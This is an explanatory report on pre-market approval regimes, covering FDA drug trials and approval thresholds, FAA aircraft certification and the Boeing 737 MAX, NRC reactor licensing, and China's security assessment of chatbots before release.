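A company first tests a drug in cells and animals to learn which doses are toxic and what dose to start with in people. Congress removed the explicit requirement for animal tests in 2022. The FDA now encourages alternatives such as computer models and chips that imitate human organs, and published a progress report in April 2026, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development 2026* (2026).

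The company then sends the FDA its results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA orders a halt, so this stage still works by notification. An ethics board must also approve the trial. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a faster route to first trials. It also said that some companies were submitting more manufacturing data than they needed to at this stage, and could save 6 to 12 months by leaving out the excess.

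Human trials normally have three phases. The success rates below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a study of nearly 10,000 development programmes by the American biotechnology industry association BIO and two data companies.

| Stage | Usual number of people | Main purpose | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a tolerable dose | 52% |
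| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs of benefit and for side effects | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Measure the benefit against a control group | 58% |
| Application | None | Weigh the benefits against the risks | 91% |

These rates, multiplied together, mean that about 8 in 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) put the figure at about 14 in 100, using a different method of tracking drugs through the phases. Both estimates leave out the many candidates that companies abandon before testing them in people.

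In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or a control, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment. If possible, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. This design lets the FDA distinguish the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. The trials a company relies on to prove efficacy are called pivotal trials.

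The application contains the trial data, manufacturing information and a proposed label. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the cost of review, and in return the FDA has accepted deadlines. It aims to decide on a standard application in ten months and a priority one in six, plus two months for an initial check if the drug is entirely new. If the FDA rejects a drug, it lists the deficiencies, and the company can apply again.

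Approval covers the uses on the label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote it for them. The company must report side effects and may have to run further trials. The FDA can inspect factories, require new warnings and take a drug off the market. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the agency's power is greatest before approval, when the company needs its permission to sell the drug, and drops significantly once the drug is on sale.

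### How companies act before the FDA decides

According to the BIO figures, about 85 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 drop out by the end of phase 2, about six more in phase 3, and fewer than one at the application stage. A drug takes about ten and a half years on average to get from phase 1 to approval, and the FDA's review takes little more than one of those years.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has long argued that the FDA has most of its influence in the years before it decides whether to approve a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need for its own decision to launch, so the company tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's preferred methods. Most of the cost comes from these experiments, not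 the official decision. A drug company also makes much of its profit from its newest products, so it will need the same officials' approval again and has reason to keep their trust.

Officials can influence a trial directly. The FDA urges companies to discuss their plans with it before phase 3, while they can still easily change the control group, the number of patients or the outcome that the trial measures.

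But companies would have dropped many of the drugs they abandon even without regulation, because they have their own reasons not to sell drugs that are toxic or don't work. The best evidence on what companies do without an efficacy rule comes from drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to prove only safety. After the 1962 law, the FDA had panels of experts review these drugs. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found nearly a third of them (1,051) not effective for their claimed uses, so companies had evidently been willing to sell drugs they could not have shown to work.

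Approval has this reach partly because drugs are easy to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a molecule is an identifiable product, that hospitals and funders can see when a company is running a trial, and that experts know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage. These conditions are less common elsewhere, which is one problem with proposals for an "FDA for AI".

### Two kinds of mistake

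When a regulator asks for stronger evidence, it approves fewer drugs that are useless or harmful, but it also rejects or delays more drugs that work.

By convention, the FDA accepts a trial as positive if a useless drug would have had no more than a 2.5% chance of doing as well by luck. Suppose that a trial is large enough to give a working drug a 90% chance of passing. If the FDA loosened the threshold to 10% without changing the size of the trial, that chance would rise to 97.5%.

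| Rule | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, each at 2.5% | About 1 | 190 |
| One trial at 2.5% | 25 | 100 |
| One trial at 10% | 100 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 2.5% to 10% lets through 75 more useless drugs and 75 more working ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of approving a useless drug compares with the harm of rejecting a working one. Larger trials would reduce both errors, but they cost more and take longer. A company can also run another trial after a failure, so many of the working drugs that were rejected would only be delayed.

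In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat estimated the best threshold for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. They used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of leaving patients untreated against the harm of exposing them to side effects for no benefit, and they also counted harm to trial participants. The best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which usually progresses much more slowly. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and a little too lenient for prostate cancer.

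The direction of this result is convincing, but a threshold of 25% would also change which drugs companies test. The economist Aleksey Tetenov (2016) showed that a strict threshold deters companies from testing drugs they believe to be useless. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. If a useless drug would earn $1 billion once approved, a 2.5% chance of passing is worth $25 million, which is less than the cheapest trial costs. A 25% chance is worth $250 million, so the company would profit on average from testing useless drugs. If the FDA adopted the thresholds for deadly diseases, companies would therefore probably test more useless drugs than the calculation assumes.

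Officials also have a stronger incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a useful one. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified and may testify to Congress, but dying patients usually don't know that a delayed drug could have saved them.

### The drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effects of the 1962 law. Using data from before the law, he predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, based mainly on the size of the market. The actual number fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, less than half of what his model predicted. He also found little evidence that the law had spared people from buying useless drugs, because doctors had already tended to stop prescribing drugs that disappointed them. He concluded that the law had harmed consumers overall.

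Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere, whatever the law required. A simple count also gives a trivial variation on an old drug the same weight as a major advance. And the nearly 1,100 ineffective products that the FDA identified by 1984 suggest that the market had not been removing useless drugs as reliably as Peltzman thought.

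Comparing countries helps with some of these objections. After thalidomide, Britain set up a committee to check the safety of new drugs, but it did not require proof of efficacy until the 1970s. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared how many new drugs American and British companies produced for a given amount of research spending. Over the 1960s, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had causes other than American regulation, but that regulation may have roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

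The pharmacologist William Wardell found in 1973 that drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one. He called this the "drug lag", and the phrase became a slogan for people who wanted a faster FDA. The slow reviews they complained about have largely gone. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, against 366 for its European counterpart, and that the United States was first to approve most of the drugs that both accepted. Trials still take years, however, and faster reviews don't shorten them.

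Approval does better on the test of early influence than any of the tools that act earlier. It changed how companies design trials, delayed many products and kept others from existing. Britain offers a reasonable if imperfect comparison. Hardly anyone doubts that approval had an effect, though Peltzman and his critics disagree about how large it was and whether patients gained from it.

### What trials catch and what they miss

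In January 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in phase 2 trials but disappointed in phase 3. Fourteen were ineffective, one was unsafe, and seven were both. One of the best known is torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%. Doctors hoped it would prevent heart attacks, but in a trial of some 15,000 people, those who took it had a 58% higher risk of death. Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006 and abandoned the drug.

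The FDA chose these cases to illustrate the value of phase 3, so they can't show how often such reversals happen. About 42% of drugs fail at this phase in the BIO figures, which suggests that failure is common, although companies stop some drugs for commercial reasons. Torcetrapib is still good evidence for requiring large trials before sale, because without that requirement a company could have started selling the drug on the strength of the cholesterol results.

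Harms are also discovered after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. The FDA took safety action on 71 of them (32%). The actions were 3 withdrawals, 61 new "boxed" warnings (the most serious kind) and 59 public safety communications. The first action typically came about four years after approval.

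Only three drugs left the market, and most of the rest remained useful with better warnings. Some late discoveries are also unavoidable. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases. But problems were about twice as common among drugs that the FDA approved close to a review deadline. This may be because deadlines sometimes hurry officials, or because difficult applications are more likely to take until the deadline. The AI Now Institute also worries about the fees that come with the deadlines. The FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay these fees, which may make it too responsive to them.

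### Accelerated approval

During the AIDS epidemic, activists demanded access to drugs that might help, even before companies had proved that the drugs prolonged life. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

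The leukaemia drug imatinib is one of the best results. The FDA approved it in 2001 because of its effect on patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that its benefits later showed up in national death rates. But Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) found a mixed record for cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Of 46 approved uses, 29 had gained full approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided after a median of more than six years. Confirmatory trials had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer or better in only 20 of the 46 uses.

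Some of the other drugs may help patients in ways that the trials did not measure or were too small to detect. Even so, patients took many drugs for years without knowing whether they worked. Removing a drug from the market can also be slow. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but stayed on sale until 2023. The manufacturer had little reason to hurry, since it could keep selling the drug.

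Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by simplifying withdrawal. Draft guidance from March 2023 recommended randomised trials for cancer drugs over trials without a control group (Citeline's *US FDA Formalizes ‘One-Trial’ Approach For Oncology Accelerated Approval*). But the FDA also grants ordinary approval on surrogate endpoints, without the automatic duty to confirm the benefit. A study in *JAMA* in July 2026 found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were ordinary approvals of this kind for additional uses (RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*).

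### One pivotal trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually asked for two pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress let it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and it increasingly did so. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had a single pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogues the studies behind new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and finds that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study.

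In February 2026 Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that the agency would require one trial by default. The policy mostly affects drugs for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs already often needed only one (AJMC). They acknowledged that requiring two trials cuts the chance of approving an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but argued that companies now understand the biology of their drugs much better and rarely test inert ones. They also argued that a second trial adds little if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, and that reviewers would do better to examine one trial closely.

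Their argument depends on what share of tested drugs work. In the earlier example half of them did, and with a single trial at the 2.5% threshold, fewer than 3% of the approved drugs were useless. If only 1 in 20 worked, about a third of the approved drugs would be useless. Four months later, the FDA accepted this point in revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warning that the usual 2.5% may be too lenient for a single trial when scientists understand the disease and the drug poorly.

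Under the draft, a company with one trial has two main routes. It can supply strong confirmatory evidence, normally from good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Otherwise the trial itself must be "highly persuasive", with an important outcome such as survival, consistent results across different groups of patients and little missing data. Evidence from early-phase research may then be enough to support the trial. According to the draft, two trials with different designs can also be more convincing than two identical ones, because the same hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. This weakens Makary and Prasad's case somewhat, since a company could address their worry about flawed designs by running a second, different trial.

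Former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced its single-trial policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Another critic, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, thought the policy was inconsistent with the FDA's recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence.

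The FDA has gone further for the rarest conditions. In November 2025 Makary and Prasad introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway, and draft guidance followed in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026)). The pathway covers treatments, such as gene editing, that developers tailor to a known genetic fault. So few patients share each fault that two large trials would be impossible, and the FDA must either accept weaker evidence or approve almost nothing. In October 2026 the FDA (2026) began consulting on a separate framework for all rare diseases.

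It is too early to know how these changes have affected new drugs, and the agency is unsettled. Makary resigned in May 2026, and the resignation of his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper (2026), *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In July Diamantas had backtracked on policies that Makary issued in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The guidance on single trials came out in June as a draft, and even final guidance would not bind the FDA. The agency also had more than 1,000 vacancies in November, after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A company planning a phase 3 trial now might not apply for approval until about 2030. It has to guess what evidence officials will want by then, and a cautious company may run two trials anyway.

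## Certification of aircraft and nuclear reactors

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors examine a design in detail while engineers are still working on it, and give permission in stages. The FDA learns most of what it knows about a new drug from trials in patients, but these regulators can't rely on trials in the same way, because the failures they fear most are extremely rare and can kill hundreds of people at once.

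### How an airliner gets its certificate

The US government has certified aircraft designs since 1927. Congress created today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites this as an example of a government acting only after a catastrophe.

A company with a new airliner goes through five steps:

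1. It agrees a certification basis with the FAA, which is the list of rules the design must meet. These are usually the standards in force on the date of application, so they don't change halfway through. If the aircraft has a feature that the standards did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
2. It proposes how to show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, inspection or flight.
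3. It carries out the analysis and ground tests. Engineers load a wing to 150% of the greatest force it should ever meet in service, for example.
4. Its own pilots fly the aircraft, and then FAA pilots join the official flight tests.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design.

The company needs separate approval for production, because a factory can build a good design badly. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA says a new type usually takes five to nine years to certify, and a modified version of an existing type takes three to five.

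### One catastrophe in a billion hours

The FAA expects manufacturers to show that each failure that could destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To set this figure, regulators started from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, on little more than a guess, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the one in ten million equally among them.

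No test programme could confirm such a low rate. If a failure has probability *p* in any hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. After *n* hours with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

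A manufacturer that flies its test aircraft for 3,000 hours without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is probably below one per 1,000 flight hours. Showing that it is probably below one per billion would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years with a hundred aircraft flying day and night.

Engineers get round this by testing the parts and calculating how often the whole aircraft would fail. They can show that a hydraulic system fails less than once in 10,000 hours by running it for 30,000 hours without a failure. If an aircraft has three such systems and they fail independently, it should lose all three in the same hour only once in a trillion hours. But if even one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, the aircraft would lose them all about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. In 1989 the tail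 engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people.

The calculations are least reliable for new technology, which has no record of past failures. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two failed in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. The FAA had written special conditions for these batteries years earlier.

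Software needs a different approach because it does not wear out. An industry standard, DO-178, sets out how developers must write and test it, and makes them trace the code back to written requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which argues that regulators should set numerical limits on AI failures too, reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. That may be literally true, but software that meets its requirements can still crash an aircraft if the requirements are wrong.

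Because any of this analysis may be wrong, aviation relies heavily on investigating accidents. In the United States, an independent board works out why an aircraft crashed, and the FAA can order every owner to fix the fault. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification doesn't explain all of this improvement, because much of it came from better engines, navigation and pilot training.

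### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that the company was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The new engines sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added flight control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

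Boeing rated this malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to let it move the tail about four times as far, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft did not learn of the change.

The FAA treated the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original 737 and amended that aircraft's 1967 certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Unlike a new aircraft, a derivative does not have to meet the latest standards in every respect, and Boeing obtained an exception from newer rules on cockpit alerts. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised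 Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required it. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. As with the metal hip, a long series of modest changes had led to a product that differed from the original in ways few people had examined.

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check compliance on the agency's behalf, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking for the 737 MAX. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a survey that year, 39% of the Boeing staff who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

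The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor but let the aircraft keep flying, even after it estimated in December that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after takeoff, killing another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA began requiring simulator training.

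### Depending on the company's expertise

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The House committee's Democratic staff replied in their report that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the system was flawed, and they blamed regulatory capture. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance was poorly suited to new technology in old models, and that the Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough.

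The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also goes back decades, so it was part of the system that made flying so safe. The more specific mistake with the MAX was relying on Boeing to identify which parts of the design were new and dangerous. A regulator can leave much of the checking to the company if it knows enough to choose what to check itself.

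Congress tried to correct this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring them. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a new critical feature before delegating certification work on it.

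These are sensible changes, but the reform is incomplete. In mid-2026 the watchdog still listed its recommendation to update the rule on derivatives as open. In 2021 the FAA was still short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee said that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even while the MAX was grounded and under intense scrutiny.

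### Licensing a reactor

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve both a reactor's design and its site. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes two established routes. Under the older one, Part 50, a company first gets a construction permit, which requires only a preliminary design, and later applies for an operating licence. Under Part 52, it can get a single licence to build and operate the reactor. It may also obtain an early site permit, which settles questions about the location in advance.

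A company that uses the two-step route can start building sooner and keep refining the design, but it may spend billions on a plant that never operates commercially. This happened at Shoreham on Long Island, where a utility finished a reactor for about $6 billion in the 1980s. The plant closed after local authorities refused to take part in evacuation planning. The single licence reduces this risk, but the company has to settle much more of the design before it starts building.

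The NRC's goal is that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most newer designs should do better, but a new design has no operating record, so its builder has to rely on analysis, much as an aircraft maker does.

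### Where safety cases came from

In Britain, the analysis took the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases developed after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 spread radioactive material across the countryside. The government began to license nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants in writing to an inspectorate. Other industries adopted safety cases, usually after their own disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and the government made them compulsory in 1992.

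A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. X-energy, an American reactor company, plans to use fuel particles with a coating that should hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. It expects this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for a conventional reactor. To make that case, it would need evidence that the coating survives the worst temperatures the reactor could reach, that the factory produces few defective particles, and that no plausible accident makes the reactor hotter than the tests did. American applicants present this sort of evidence in a safety analysis report, though the NRC has traditionally set more detailed rules than British inspectors do.

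Safety cases suit new designs because the regulator does not have to write a rule for every feature in advance. But the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

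### Why reactors cost so much

Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. President Trump's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It accuses the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard to the cost, and points out that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more money.

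The dates fit this explanation only partly. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to the end of the decade. Many of the cancellations came before the stricter rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities made these earlier cancellations because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

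Researchers disagree about how much regulation added to the price of the plants that utilities did build. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that changing rules had quadrupled the price, on top of inflation. When the rules changed during construction, companies had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, also attributed most of the rise in the 1970s to new safety requirements.

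*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 to expenses such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry's estimates assumed. These figures do not settle how much regulation raised costs, because some of the supervision was there to satisfy the regulator.

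The two reactors that Trump mentioned, at Vogtle in Georgia, are a clearer case of bad management. The NRC licensed them in 2012, but they started up about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began, suppliers delivered faulty components, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, reduced its costs by building similar designs repeatedly, according to Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), although the figures came from the state-owned utility. Regulation probably explains much of the rise in construction costs in the 1970s and 1980s, when the rules kept changing, and far less of the recent overruns.

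### Faster licensing since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, required the NRC to reduce licensing fees, improve its ability to review new technology and speed up approvals at existing power plant sites, according to C3 News Magazine. It also required the NRC to regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a new reactor can be built and operated, with a cap on fees to enforce the deadline. He also ordered it to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

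Part 53, a new set of reactor rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Congress had asked for it in 2019 because the existing rules suited large water-cooled reactors, and other designs needed many exemptions. Companies that choose Part 53 can use risk analysis to work out which safety features their reactor needs. NRC officials expect the new rules to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

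More changes followed in the autumn. The NRC will let companies use test data from military and Energy Department reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Hearings on disputed applications often took years but should now take about one year, because they will run alongside the technical review instead of after it (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The NRC's independent safety committee will focus on novel designs and important safety questions. The order called for a complete revision of the rules by late November 2026, but the NRC proposed its broad overhaul only in September.

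The NRC has approved construction of three commercial plants this year:

| Plant | Applied | Permit | Against the NRC's original schedule | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | March 2024 | March 2026 | Five months early | Began in April 2026 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | May 2025 | September 2026 | Four months early | No date announced |
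| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | March 2025 | November 2026 | On time | Dow has not decided whether to build |

All three companies applied before Part 53 existed, so the rule can't explain the speed of their reviews. The order may not explain much of it either. The NRC had already shortened TerraPower's schedule in February 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, according to Nuclear News' *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). In Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026), an NRC official said that all seven of the agency's recent reviews of advanced reactors had finished on or ahead of schedule. The utility at Clinch River already held an early site permit, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

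The permits also cover only construction, and each plant needs a separate licence to operate. The 18-month limit is for permission to build and operate, so the NRC has not yet shown that it can meet it.

Fuel supply and cost, as well as licensing, are holding these plants back. Kemmerer is due to be finished in 2030, three years later than the government first planned, partly because TerraPower lost its expected supply of Russian fuel after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Tennessee Valley Authority is still negotiating over who will bear the costs. Dow wants to be sure that its plant is affordable and competitive, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

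It will take far longer to find out whether faster reviews make reactors less safe. The three plants would have six reactors. Even if all six ran for 60 years without an accident, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the accident rate was probably below one in 120 per reactor per year, whereas the NRC's goal is one in 10,000.

### Effects on designs

Certification affects an airliner's design years before anyone flies in it. A manufacturer has to show that everyone on a full aircraft can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, so its engineers must plan the doors and seats around that requirement. Certification's effect on safety is harder to estimate, since every major market requires it and manufacturers have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

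Amateur-built aircraft, which don't need a type certificate in the United States, are the closest thing to a comparison group. In 2011 they made up about 10% of the country's private and other non-airline fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Some of the difference must come from amateur workmanship and from pilots who are new to an unusual aircraft.

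Nuclear regulators arguably had an influence even earlier. In the late 1940s an American safety committee, a forerunner of the one whose role the NRC has just narrowed, decided that more powerful reactors should be built further from where people lived. General Electric did not want to clear so much land around a test reactor at West Milton, New York, so it proposed enclosing the reactor in a huge steel sphere, and the committee agreed. Containment later became standard in the United States. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable structure, and its designers had not faced a strong independent regulator. The two reactors differed in many other ways, but the committee's rule led unusually directly to the steel sphere.

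## Government review of AI models before release

The US government has certified aircraft for almost a century, but no government reviewed AI models before release until 2023. China was first, requiring an assessment of public chatbots. The EU followed with legal duties for developers of large models. Britain and the United States rely on companies to volunteer their models for testing. However, in June 2026 the US government forced one company's newest models offline and persuaded another to hold back its models.

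### China's filing system

Since 15 August 2023, a company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which almost any chatbot could. The company applies to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The local office reviews the file and passes it to the national office. Officials call this "filing", but in practice it is approval, because the company can't launch until they accept the file.

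A technical document from February 2024 sets out the test and became the basis for a national standard in 2025. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from undermining the socialist system to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. It adds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a sample from each set.

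| Questions | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| That the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything Chinese or political. The samples are also large enough to catch a model that clearly falls short. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 questions. But the standard allows one bad answer in ten, and the company writes its own questions.

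Officials therefore run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked competitors for advice, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt, after several months. This account is direct evidence that testing delayed a model and led to changes in it, though it comes from one anonymous person.

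The rules also seem to have delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. The company unveiled it in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services. Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product or find enough computing power. The process has not kept many companies out permanently. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

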